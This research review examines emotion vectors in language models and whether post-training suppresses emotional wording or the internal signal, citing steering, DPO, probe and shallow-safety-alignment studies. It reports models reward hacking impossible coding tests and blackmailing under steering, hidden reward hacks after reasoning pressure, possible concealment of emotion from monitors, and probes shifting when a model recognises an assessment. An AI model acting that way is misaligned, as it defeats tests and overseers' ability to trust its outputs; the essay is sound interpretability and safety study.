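They also steered with deflection vectors in the blackmail test, where the effects were modest or insignificant. They reason that a vector for private anger should have increased blackmail at high enough strengths. This argument is weakened by the results for the ordinary anger vector, which raised the blackmail rate only up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At the highest strength, steering toward anger made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Still, the ordinary anger vector clearly changed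 the model's behaviour, and the deflection vectors had much less effect.

### Desperation that changes the code but not the tone

An ordinary emotion vector can also affect a model's actions more visibly than its writing. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could either say the task was impossible or reward hack, meaning pass the tests with a trick that defeats their purpose. The researchers steered the model with the "desperate" and "calm" vectors at strengths from −0.1 to +0.1.

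| Steering vector | Reward hacking at −0.1 | Reward hacking at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit that Python's built-in function could not meet. The test lists were evenly spaced sequences, whose sums a short formula gives almost instantly. Without steering, Sonnet used this trick in 30% of attempts. With steering at a strength of 0.05, it used the trick in every attempt when the researchers added "desperate" or subtracted "calm", and never when they subtracted "desperate" or added "calm".

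In the published transcript with "desperate" added, Sonnet tries the honest solution, finds it too slow, and examines the tests. It then writes a function that checks at most ten numbers and applies the formula if they are evenly spaced. A list that departed from the pattern after those numbers would get a wrong answer with no warning. The accompanying explanation is methodical, and the researchers found no clear signs of desperation in it.

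Subtracting "calm" led to much the same trick, but the tone was very different. Sonnet's output included self-interruptions in capital letters, a question about whether it was supposed to "CHEAT", and celebration when the tests passed. These outbursts generally became more noticeable as the researchers subtracted "calm" more strongly.

The two vectors may differ in how easily their preferred words fit a programming task. The "desperate" vector promotes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", which rarely fit a discussion of list sums, while interjections and capital letters can appear almost anywhere. The researchers also judged emotion from the finished text, which can hide small increases in the logits of emotional words.

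The "desperate" vector's effect on tone also depends on the situation. At the same strength of 0.05, it raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% in a version of the blackmail test, and the model's reasoning became openly frantic, with repeated references to its death and the minutes remaining. The comparison is inexact because the blackmail experiments used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, but it suggests that desperation could still produce desperate words after post-training, and that the coding task gave it less opportunity to do so.

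The coding experiment therefore shows that an emotion vector can influence a model's actions without showing in its wording. For monitoring, this means a calm explanation is not good evidence that desperation played no part in a decision. The "desperate" vector's activation also rose in an unsteered transcript as Sonnet's attempts failed, then fell once its trick had passed the tests, so the signal is not just a product of steering.

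The experiment doesn't show that post-training caused the separation. A base model continuing a programmer's work log might also cut corners under pressure and describe the code in a neutral tone, as programmers often do. To test this, researchers could start the base and post-trained models from the same partly completed transcript and steer each with its own "desperate" vector. If post-training gates emotional wording, cheating should rise by a similar amount in both models, but emotional wording should rise more in the base model.

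### Whether training for calm teaches concealment

Sofroniew and colleagues worry that if training against emotional expression teaches a model to conceal its negative emotion representations, this concealment could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. They compare this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

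The deflection vectors make such concealment more plausible because they suggest that a model can already represent a person who is hiding an emotion. If a developer rewards calm answers to insults, training could make the model represent either an assistant that is not angry or one that is hiding its anger. The reward would be the same for both, since it depends only on the text.

The warning remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not test it by training a model against emotional expression. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), contains a parallel from outside emotion. In a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

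However, a calm reply can be appropriate without hiding anything, as when a doctor concentrating on helping speaks evenly to a frightened patient. In the prompts that Sofroniew and colleagues wrote to separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, activation of the "loving" vector rose substantially between the user's message and the start of the reply in every scenario, including those where the user had just lost a job or complained that Sonnet's last answer was useless. In another conversation, an overexcited user's message barely activated the "calm" vector, but Sonnet's measured reply activated it. In these cases, the tone of the reply matches an emotion that is active inside the model.

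Sofroniew and colleagues don't recommend that models express every emotion. Their plain-language summary includes "composed empathy" and resilience under pressure among the healthy patterns that developers could add to pretraining data. They favour shaping emotional responses during pretraining because it might change the representations, whereas penalising emotional displays later might change only the text. They also caution against removing every negative representation, since a model without them might fail to recognise an alarming situation.

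Even the active deflection vector in Sonnet's replies to insults is weak evidence of concealment. It shows that the model represents a reply in which anger would be plausible but is absent, which could describe a patient speaker as well as a secretive one. To show concealment, researchers would need to find an emotion that still affects the model's decisions while its text denies or omits it, and show that training had widened this gap between decisions and text. Training for a calmer tone does not necessarily widen the gap, since preference training has lowered both emotional expression and the internal signal in at least one model.

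## How expression changes after training, and whether the internal signal falls with it

Post-training can either lower or raise the distress a language model expresses. In what appears to be the only published comparison of distress in matched base and chat-tuned models, it lowered expressed distress in Qwen and OLMo and raised it in Google's Gemma. The researchers then trained Gemma to stay calm, and emotional signals in its middle layers fell along with the emotional words. This counts against gating in that case, because gating would suppress the words but leave the internal signals intact. Nobody seems to have taken the same internal measurements in Qwen or OLMo, where ordinary post-training lowered expressed distress.

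### Rejecting every answer

For *Gemma Needs Help*, Anna Soligo, Vladimir Mikulik and William Saunders gave models a task and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong, in conversations of three to eight turns. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as making 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step. Others were simple questions ("What is the capital of France?") or real requests from chatbot users. Most rejections were neutral, but some were insulting, disappointed or sarcastic.

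Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative passage in each reply and rated its frustration from 0 to 10. It was told to count only explicitly emotional language, so a long series of failures would not raise the score by itself. Replies scored 1 or 2 contain apologies for failing again, those scored 5 or 6 include lines like "Why is my brain struggling?", and those scored near 10 turn into capital letters and sad faces. The researchers treat 5 and above as high frustration. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 replies, 78% of its ratings were within one point of Sonnet's.

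Gemma 3 27B reached high frustration in more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

Two control experiments help explain the rise. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", the average on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7. When they kept the rejections but hid the model's earlier replies, about 14% of puzzle replies showed high frustration by the fifth turn, instead of about 80%. Gemma's distress therefore depends partly on distress already in the transcript, so a fair comparison of two models has to start both from the same transcript.

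### The same openings for base and chat-tuned models

The researchers made prefills from 20 high-frustration replies by chat-tuned Gemma, ten to number puzzles and ten to text questions. Claude Sonnet 4 marked where emotional language first appeared in each reply. The researchers cut each puzzle reply at two points, 20 tokens in and at the first emotional expression. They cut the text replies only at the first emotional expression, because earlier cuts produced very little emotion. Claude then paraphrased the truncated replies so that Gemma would not have the advantage of continuing its own style. Base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 32B each wrote 50 continuations of every prefill, and the judge scored only the new text.

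The base models behaved similarly. None averaged above 1.5 on the puzzles. They showed more emotion on the text questions, where 5% of base Qwen's continuations, 8% of base Gemma's and 14% of base OLMo's were high-frustration.

Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. The contrast was clearest after the early cut. Chat-tuned Gemma went from a neutral start to high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for base Gemma and 0% for chat-tuned Qwen and OLMo.

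The difference between 6% and 2% is uncertain because it represents about 30 continuations out of 500 versus 10 out of 500, all from the same ten puzzle conversations. One or two unusual conversations could account for much of it. Claude also paraphrased only the final reply in each conversation, so the earlier turns still contained chat-tuned Gemma's own words, which may have made it easier for that model to continue expressing distress. These problems don't cast much doubt on the main finding about Gemma, since its chat-tuned version also expressed by far the most distress of the open models in the ordinary conversations.

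Qwen and OLMo therefore show some suppression, though their base models expressed little distress on the puzzles to begin with. The continuations can't show how post-training lowered expressed distress, because weaker activation, lower gain and a stronger preference for sober words would all produce calmer text. Qwen would be a good model to study further, because in the steering experiments described earlier, steering a smaller chat-tuned Qwen model towards anger almost never produced an angry reply.

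### Training Gemma to stay calm

To make calm training examples, the researchers added reassurance to the prompts, such as telling Gemma that it was "naturally calm and centered". This lowered its average frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2. They kept only the conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1, then removed the reassurance from the prompts. They paired each calm reply with a frustrated one (scored 3 or more) to the same puzzle after the same number of turns, which gave 280 pairs for direct preference optimisation.

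One pass of DPO over these pairs cut high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%. All the training examples were number puzzles, but frustration also fell on text questions and in open-ended conversations where another model tried to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration. Scores did not fall on tests of mathematics and reasoning or on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding. DPO seems to have changed how Gemma responds to failure without damaging its general knowledge of emotions.

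The preferred replies still contained some emotional language. One that the judge scored 0 includes the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". The rejected replies were mostly moderate, with two-thirds scoring exactly 3. The training pairs probably taught Gemma more to keep working on the problem after an apology than to avoid emotional words altogether.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary instruction data, but frustration did not fall. In the conversations with insulting, disappointed or sarcastic users, average reply length rose from 447 words to 836, and the researchers suspect that longer replies gave the model more opportunities to express emotion. The judge rates only the worst passage, so a longer reply can score higher even if its typical sentence is no more emotional.

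DPO also did not stop Gemma from continuing severe distress once it had begun. The researchers took replies that scored 7 or more, cut them 200 tokens before the end and paraphrased them. The DPO model continued with high frustration 38% of the time, which was less often than the original chat-tuned Gemma and about as often as the base model. If DPO had greatly lowered the gain throughout a reply, we would expect calmer continuations than the base model's. Instead, the route from a distressed context to distressed words still seems to work once the context is distressed enough. (Whether the training mainly protects the start of a reply is a separate question.)

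### Which layers the training had to change

The researchers trained Gemma with low-rank adapters, small sets of new weights added to a layer while its original weights stay fixed. This let them repeat the DPO run with adapters in only some layers and see which layers had to change. They evaluated each version on 100 samples per test.

| Layers with adapters | Effect on expressed frustration |
|---|---|
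| Last 20 layers | Too little |
| Last 30 layers | Close to training every layer |
| Only 25–30, or only 30–35 | Close to training every layer, with averages below 1.1 on every test |
| Only 20–25, or only 35–40 | Large, but slightly smaller |
| Layers between 40 and 50 | Very small |

The researchers argue that if DPO had only altered expression, adapters in the final layers should have been enough. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that the last layers receive an intact emotional signal and filter out the emotional words.

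The adapter experiments show where training can change the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the emotion itself declined. Suppose that layer 20 represents frustration and layer 35 turns this into a tendency to write "I give up". An adapter at layer 30 could reduce the frustration signal, but an adapter at layer 35 could instead make that layer respond less to the signal, which would be gating in the middle of the network. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the signal.

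### Measuring emotion inside the calmer model

The researchers built an emotion detector from the logit lens. They sorted the words in Gemma's vocabulary by whether they described anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear or sadness, which gave about 1,200 emotion tokens. They used the lens to get a logit for each of these tokens at a given layer and position, then compared each logit with its usual value in 500 samples of ordinary chatbot conversations:

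emotion score = average over the emotion's tokens of (logit − usual mean) ÷ usual standard deviation

A score of 1 means the layer promotes words for that emotion one standard deviation more than usual. All logits tended to rise and fall together during a conversation, so the researchers also estimated this shared movement from random tokens and removed it.

They ran the original chat-tuned Gemma and the DPO model on the same frustrated conversations:

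| Measurement | Original Gemma | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Anger at the end of the first turn (one conversation, layers 30–40) | 0.6 | At most 0.2 |
| Highest score for a negative emotion at any layer (average of 12 conversations) | About 1.5 | About 0.5 |

In the original model, the internal signal for negative emotions was already elevated in the 20 tokens before the first emotional expression, most strongly in the middle layers. After DPO, the signal's peak was about a third as high.

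The emotional signal in the middle layers fell by two-thirds, which would lead to fewer emotional words even if the gain had not changed. If DPO had lowered only the gain, as the gating explanation holds, those layers should have carried about the same signal as before, and the difference should have appeared later, on the way to the output. The drop also agrees with the adapter experiments, because it occurred in roughly the layers where training was most effective.

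### Whether the detector could have been fooled

Calmer text is the most obvious confound, because a detector that responds to emotional language will give a calm reply a low score regardless of the model's internal state. The researchers avoided this by having the DPO model process the original model's frustrated replies word for word, so calmer text can't explain the lower scores.

However, some of the gap may arise because the original Gemma generated the replies used to test both models, while the DPO model only processed them. Just before each emotional word, the original Gemma was in a state that led it to produce that word, whereas the DPO model was processing text that included words it would rarely generate. Running base Gemma on the same conversations would help check this, as would running both chat-tuned versions on frustrated replies from a third model.

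The detector is also only an indirect measure of an emotion vector's activation. It measures how strongly a layer's state promotes emotional words, which depends on both emotion and word choice. DPO cannot have lowered the scores by changing the output matrix, because the adapters did not alter it. But DPO could have trained the middle layers to add a second signal that favours sober words and cancels the vocabulary of frustration. The scores would then fall even if the frustration vector stayed at full strength. The detector would also miss frustration that influences later layers without promoting any emotional words. The researchers acknowledge that hidden emotion may be hard to detect when the only ground truth is the sentiment of the text.

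Running the matched test described earlier on the original and DPO versions of Gemma would measure activation and gain separately. Until someone does this, the best reading is that the DPO model does not carry a full emotional signal through the middle layers and then lose it near the output. Some gating before or within the middle layers remains possible.

This experiment shows that training on text alone can lower an internal emotional signal as well as its expression. But it too compares a chat-tuned model with a further-trained copy of itself, so it doesn't show what happened when Google turned base Gemma into a chat model, or when post-training reduced distress in Qwen and OLMo. The researchers share Anthropic's worry about concealment in more capable models, and they would prefer developers to prevent the instability earlier in training.

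### Muted replies to emotional users

Other evidence for gating comes from models that recognise a user's emotion but answer in a neutral tone. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) assembled about 400,000 Reddit-style comments, some real and some rewritten or generated by a model. Qwen3-32B labelled each one as neutral or as one of six emotions. Probes on the final layer of chat-tuned Qwen3-4B identified the label 79% of the time, and probes on Llama 3.2 3B did so 77% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

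The two models' replies showed much less of this emotion. Zhang and Zhong had Qwen3-32B classify the emotion in each reply, then calculated how often it matched the emotion in the user's comment. They repeated the test after adding a one-line system prompt, "You are very emotional."

| User's emotion | Qwen, no system prompt | Qwen, emotional prompt | Llama, no system prompt | Llama, emotional prompt |
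|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18% | 9% | 16% | 20% |
| Disgust | 14% | 7% | 8% | 6% |
| Fear | 40% | 48% | 37% | 50% |
| Sadness | 56% | 95% | 49% | 82% |
| Joy | 81% | 76% | 58% | 56% |
| Surprise | 17% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Neutral | 83% | 21% | 88% | 33% |

The system prompt made the replies more emotional, but it mostly made them sad. With the prompt, only about 15% of the replies classified as sad were answers to sad users, down from about 50%. Qwen answered angry users with anger even less often than without the prompt. Across all comments, the share of replies that matched the user's emotion fell from 59% to 32% in Qwen and from 56% to 35% in Llama.

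A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the default tone can't come from a permanent inability to write emotional text. If training gates the path from emotion representations to words, that gating must depend on context. The prompt may have lifted the gating, increased the activation of the sadness representation, or made sorrowful phrases more likely, and the replies alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

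The labels also need some caution. Qwen3-32B both labelled the comments and judged the replies, so its biases could affect both sides of the comparison. In one published example, the comment "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" is labelled "sadness".

Emotion information survives post-training in Zhang and Zhong's experiments, as in other probing studies, but it doesn't consistently become clearer. The researchers conclude that post-training sharpens emotion representations, but with the same plain text as input, probe accuracy rose slightly after post-training in all four Qwen models and fell in all three Llama models (from 0.761 to 0.737 in Llama 3.1 8B). The Llama models matched or passed their base versions only with the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is.

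A further experiment found that probes could still identify the user's original emotion hundreds of tokens into a reply, with anger and fear lasting longest. The probes identify the user's emotion, and the reply is usually about whatever made the user angry. The model can also attend to the user's message as it writes. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model is holding back anger while it writes calmly.

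### Why a calm answer to an angry user is weak evidence of a blocked path

*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) compared the emotion in users' messages with the emotion in replies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using ten emotions from a set of conversations about personal experiences. A probe at layer 11 identified the emotion in descriptions of these experiences 63.6% of the time. A classifier that used only word counts was right 54.6% of the time, so the model's representation added about nine points.

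The researchers then generated 20 replies per emotion and compared each message and reply with the layer-11 direction for the user's emotion. Cosine similarity averaged 0.239 for the messages and 0.125 for the replies, and 77% of replies were less aligned with that direction than the message they answered.

| User's emotion | Average fall in alignment |
|---|---|
| Furious | 0.269 |
| Angry | 0.229 |
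| Devastated | 0.166 |
| Afraid | 0.140 |
| Terrified | 0.135 |
| Anxious | 0.086 |
| Sad | 0.085 |
| Lonely | 0.077 |
| Hopeful | 0.017 |
| Grateful | −0.070 (a rise) |

These figures measure how much anger the text of a reply conveys, because the researchers fed the finished text back through the model on its own and averaged its activations. They do not show whether the model had an emotional signal that failed to reach the words. One model might represent no anger while replying, and another might represent strong anger but have lost the path to angry words. If both wrote the same calm sentence, this method would give them the same score.

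The researchers also recorded activations while the model was writing and found that alignment with the user's emotion generally fell towards the end of each reply. This is closer to the measurement needed to test for gating, but falling activation would, if anything, be evidence against it.

In most conversations, the model has no reason to share the user's anger. Someone who has just found a dent in their car door usually wants sympathy or advice, not a furious reply. To show that the path is blocked, a study would have to find an emotion representation that is active as the model prepares or writes its own reply, and show that it affects the words less than it does in the base model.

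The differences between emotions also fit the idea that the model is responding as a listener. In both this study and Zhang and Zhong's, replies kept more of a user's sadness than of their anger. People often respond to grief with some sadness of their own, but rarely respond to a stranger's anger at a third party with equal anger. A general block on negative emotion would reduce both. Post-training could still have targeted anger, so the pattern doesn't rule out gating for that emotion.

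Bollepally and colleagues accept that a calmer reply may be appropriate, and that their results can't distinguish this explanation from a trained preference for positive language. In the system prompt, they also told the model to act as a medical assistant and reply in one or two sentences, which would encourage an even tone in almost any chat-tuned model. They did not test the base model.

### Emotion probes and expressed emotion in Claude

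In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic directly compared the model's internal and expressed emotion. It asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. It scored the replies with emotion probes on the model's activations and with another model's ratings of the emotion in the text.

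The two kinds of score agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.46 for valence, 0.45 for depression and 0.18 for calm. Even at 0.46, the probe accounts for only about 21% of the variation in judged expression. Noise in the probes and the ratings would lower these figures, so they don't by themselves suggest that the model suppresses anything.

Anthropic also looked for replies in which the probes detected negative emotion and the judge did not, and found mostly cases where the model described an emotion without expressing it. In one reply, the model wrote of "something that functions like resistance" and added that this was not exactly distress. The judge gave the reply 1.2 out of 10 for expressed emotion, but activation of depression concepts was two standard deviations above average. This is unsurprising, since emotion vectors represent concepts and the model was discussing distress.

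When tasks went wrong, the probe readings often matched the text. In one case, a broken tool returned no output through 847 attempts. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose gradually, and the model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". Evidently, the representation of desperation could still lead to desperate words in this chat-tuned model, even in a programming task.

Conversations with distressed users come closest to the pattern that gating predicts. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes became distressed along with the user. Later models generally stay calm and supportive, yet in Mythos Preview, messages from distressed users strongly activated negative emotion concepts on the token just before the reply. This activation may only reflect sympathy, since supportive replies often begin by saying something like "I'm so sorry", or the probes may be responding to the user's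 emotion. Running probes on Opus 4.1 and a later model with the same messages would show whether the internal signal fell as the mirroring stopped.

Probe readings can also depend on whether the model recognises a test. *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5, describes an experiment that introduced some questions as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team. With this introduction, readings for joy and tranquillity rose, and those for sadness and fear fell. The commentary suggests that training the model to seem content during assessments may have changed its internal signals too, or that the introduction may have told the model that no distressed user was present. If the first explanation is right, a fall in both expression and probe readings during a test might not carry over to ordinary use.

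Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 expressed distress slightly less often during post-training than other recent models. Its overview of the welfare findings gives no emotion-probe readings for comparison. The company says it can't yet separate how a model's character, tone, welfare and awareness of being evaluated each affect such results.

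## Whether suppression sits in the first few tokens of a reply

If post-training weakens the path from emotion to words, it may do so only at the start of a reply. The model would open calmly, and its own calm words would keep the rest of the reply calm. Safety training worked much like this in some older chat-tuned models, which differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of an answer to a harmful request. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for emotion, and the results of the closest experiments conflict. A version of Gemma 3 trained to stay calm continued severe distress about as often as base Gemma did, but Gemma 4 quickly stopped expressing the frustration that researchers had written into its earlier replies.

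### Refusals that depend on their opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat-tuned versions. They took 330 harmful requests and had another model write a harmful answer to each. They then ran every answer through both versions of each model and compared the two predictions for the next token at each position. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

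*D*(*k*) = Σ *P*chat(*w*) · log(*P*chat(*w*) ÷ *P*base(*w*))

The sum is over every token *w* in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. Both versions process the same answer, so a difference at position 50 can't be due to different openings.

In both pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. The chat-tuned models had learned a strong preference for opening with a refusal. Llama-2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to such requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After the first few tokens, the chat-tuned models predicted the next token much as their base models did, so they were less safe when the reply already began with something other than a refusal.

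Starting the reply with a refusal was also nearly enough to make a base model safe without safety training. Without that opening, base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and base Gemma to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had presumably learned from pretraining text that people who have just refused something rarely do it in the next sentence.

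Qi and colleagues argue that the usual training methods give a model little reason to learn anything deeper. Human-written examples hardly ever show a reply that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes itself, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, the later part of a harmful reply almost never comes up for scoring. In terms of probability,

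*P*(harmful reply) = *P*(first token) × *P*(rest of the reply, given the first token)

and training can bring the product close to zero through the first factor alone. The same could happen with tone. If a model nearly always opens calmly, training will rarely see what it writes after an anguished first sentence.

### Which tokens post-training changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had earlier found a similar pattern in ordinary replies. They gave chat-tuned models 1,000 prompts and checked how highly the corresponding base model ranked each token in the replies. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The other tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank", "Remember" and "sorry". The differences shrank as the reply went on, and soon after the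 fifth token the chosen token's average rank was better than fifth.

This measurement can't establish that post-training hardly changes emotional language after the opening, because emotional words are rare even in emotional text. In the ablation experiments described earlier, stories about angry people contained fewer than two angry words per hundred, so changing one token in thirteen could easily remove them all.

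The base model was also processing the chat-tuned model's replies. A calm context makes a calm next word more likely in any model, so agreement at token 100 doesn't show what the base model would have written after its own opening, or what the chat-tuned model would write after an emotional one.

### A harm signal deep in the reply

Later models have had the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested chat-tuned models from several families and found that most refused far less often once a harmful reply was under way. They also found that the models still carried a strong internal signal that the text was harmful.

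They read this signal from the assistant header, the short run of template tokens that marks where the assistant's turn begins. They inserted a second header partway through a reply and trained linear probes on the model's activations there. The probes separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out data and kept working up to 2,500 tokens into a reply. Probes on the last ordinary token did substantially worse.

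When the researchers let a model carry on writing after the inserted header, it often refused. Some models, including one from DeepSeek, refused less reliably even then, but the probe still detected the harm. So the models represented something that had little effect on their words in the middle of a reply, which resembles the gating proposed for emotion. The comparison is limited because Zhang and colleagues studied chat-tuned models, so the signal could come from either pretraining or post-training.

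The result also suggests that a header is a better place to measure emotion than a token in the middle of a sentence, where a probe may mostly pick up the local wording. Researchers could insert a header halfway through a calm reply to bad news and measure the "sad" vector there to see what tone the model would prepare if it were starting over.

### Training can make suppression deeper

Shallow safety comes from how developers train models, and they can change it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2's chat version further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training text contained 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed abruptly by a refusal. Afterwards, the model diverged from its base version much more later in its replies, and it became far better at switching to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. Its general quality hardly changed. A judge preferred its answers to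 a reference model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, made suppression stronger without any such spliced examples. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with DPO, starting from versions whose built-in refusals had been removed. One group of models saw the preference pairs in random order. The other saw them from easy to hard in three stages, and after each stage the newly trained model became the reference that DPO compares against. At each position *t* of an unsafe reply, Kumar and colleagues measured

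δ(*t*) = log *P*before(*y*ₜ) − log *P*after(*y*ₜ)

where *y*ₜ is the token that actually stands there. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. If these are natural logarithms, training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely in one case and about 8,100 times less likely in the other.

Even standard DPO, then, had an effect well past the opening. The staged method mainly strengthened suppression everywhere rather than moving it deeper, since the total over all positions roughly tripled while suppression at the later positions rose by a factor of 2.7. The unsafe replies also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and DPO directly trains a model to make such replies less likely. Still, the extra suppression had a practical effect, as the staged models on average continued an unsafe opening about half as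 often as the models trained with standard DPO.

For studying emotional words, δ would be more useful than KL divergence because δ shows the direction of a change, and researchers can calculate it for words like "heartbreaking" and "furious" alone. KL divergence counts a new preference for "However" in the same way as a lost preference for "heartbreaking".

### The tone before the first word

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of the tone seems to be in place before the reply begins. Using the eight prompts described earlier, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion activations at the colon after "Assistant" correlated at 0.87 with those in the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message.

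Activity at the colon also reflects things the user mentioned much earlier. In one pair of prompts, the user says that married life has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" vector was substantially more active at the colon in the "really good" version.

The 0.87 correlation covers only twenty tokens, or roughly one sentence, so it is not evidence about the tone of later paragraphs. Some emotions may also be high in nearly every reply. A shared pattern, such as the rise in the "loving" vector before every reply, would raise the correlation even if the activation at the colon reflected nothing specific to the prompt. Finally, the colon and the reply both follow from the same message, so activation at the colon could predict activation in the reply without influencing it. Steering at the colon alone, then measuring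 how many tokens the change in tone lasts, would test whether this early activation affects the reply.

The published replies suggest another difficulty. When a user writes that their boss has fired them after fifteen years, Sonnet begins "That's a rough situation, especially after 15 years" and is introducing a list within 20 tokens. If chat-tuned models often express sympathy before giving practical advice, most of their emotional words will be at the start of the reply, where shallow suppression should have removed them.

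### Why tone may not work like refusal

A refusal is close to a single decision, because almost any sensible continuation of "I cannot help with that" is safe. No single sentence settles the tone of a reply in this way, since a writer can begin calmly and still call something heartbreaking in the fourth sentence.

The emotion vectors are consistent with this, since they mostly track the current or upcoming phrase. The model therefore has to determine the tone again for each new phrase.

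Suppose, for illustration, that a reply has ten sentences, each equally likely to be emotional and unaffected by the others. If 40% of a base model's replies contain at least one emotional sentence, each sentence has about a 5% chance of being emotional. If post-training made only the first sentence reliably calm, the other nine would still produce an emotional sentence in 37% of replies, so the model would hardly seem calmer.

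Post-training could bring the figure down to 2% by cutting the chance for every sentence to about 0.2%, which would be deep suppression. Or the calm first sentence could make all the later ones calmer. Shallow suppression of tone only works if tone carries over strongly from one sentence to the next.

Frustration, at least, carries over from earlier replies in Gemma 3, since hiding those replies from the model greatly reduced its distress. In another control, *Gemma Needs Help* put the whole conversation into one user message, with the earlier replies as quoted text. By the eighth turn, 77% of the replies to impossible puzzles still showed high frustration, about as many as in the normal format. The frustrated text seems to keep the tone going whether or not it appears in the assistant's own turns.

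### A test with emotional openings

The natural test is to start the reply with an emotional opening and see whether the chat-tuned model continues in the same tone. Suppose a base model writes emotionally in 40% of its replies to a set of prompts and the chat-tuned model in 2%. If the chat-tuned model continued emotionally 38% of the time when given the same emotional opening, the suppression would be shallow, whereas a rate of 5% would mean it was deep.

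The base model has to continue the same openings too, because an emotional start should make any model's reply more emotional. In the table, the base model's rate rises to 45%, but all the figures are invented.

| | Base | Chat-tuned, shallow | Chat-tuned, deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole reply | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| Continues an emotional opening | 45% | 38% | 5% |
| Suppression that remains after the opening | – | 8% | 79% |

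The last row compares the gap in log-odds between the base and chat-tuned models before and after the opening. Log-odds are better than percentages because falls from 4% to 2% and from 80% to 40% both halve the percentage, but the second is a much larger change in the model's behavior.

A few details would decide whether the result means anything:

- The openings should vary in length, for example 5, 20 and 100 tokens. If suppression covers only the first few tokens, even the shortest opening should release it.
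- Neutral openings of the same lengths would show whether the emotion matters, or only the fact that the reply has already started.
- Judges should score the new text sentence by sentence. A model that continues the grief for one sentence and then becomes composed differs from one that never leaves it.
- Base models need help to write a whole reply as an assistant. With three example answers and a system prompt, Lin and colleagues raised base Llama-2-7B's average quality score from 2.90 to 4.33 out of 5, close to the chat-tuned model's 4.47. But their examples were polite and engaging, and such examples could calm the base model before the test begins.

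Running the test in reverse, by giving the base model only the first sentence of the chat-tuned model's reply, would also help. If the base model then became as calm as the chat-tuned one, the opening alone would be enough to explain the calm reply, as the refusal openings were enough to explain safe behavior.

None of this measures gain directly. To measure it, researchers would have to add the same small amount of the "sad" vector at several positions, say the first token and the fiftieth, and compare its effect on emotional words in both models. If post-training causes suppression only in the first few tokens, the chat-tuned model's gain should be low at the first token and back to the base model's level by the fiftieth.

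### What the emotion experiments suggest

The result closest to the shallow pattern comes from the version of Gemma 3 that received extra DPO training to stay calm. It almost never became distressed in its own replies, but it continued severely distressed ones with high frustration 38% of the time, about as often as base Gemma. (The match with the invented 38% is a coincidence.)

But those openings were long, and the model had to continue something close to a full breakdown. Suppression that reached a hundred tokens into a reply might still fail there. The extra training also lowered the internal signal throughout a frustrated conversation of about 12,000 tokens. The training seems to have had effects deep into the text, but they were too weak to overcome extreme distress in the context.

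The comparison of base and chat-tuned Gemma, Qwen and OLMo weakly suggests that suppression from ordinary post-training extends beyond the first few tokens. The earliest cut came 20 tokens into the reply, and by then most of the difference that Qi and colleagues measured for safety had faded. If emotional suppression were equally shallow, the chat-tuned Qwen and OLMo models should have continued much like their base models, but they stayed calmer.

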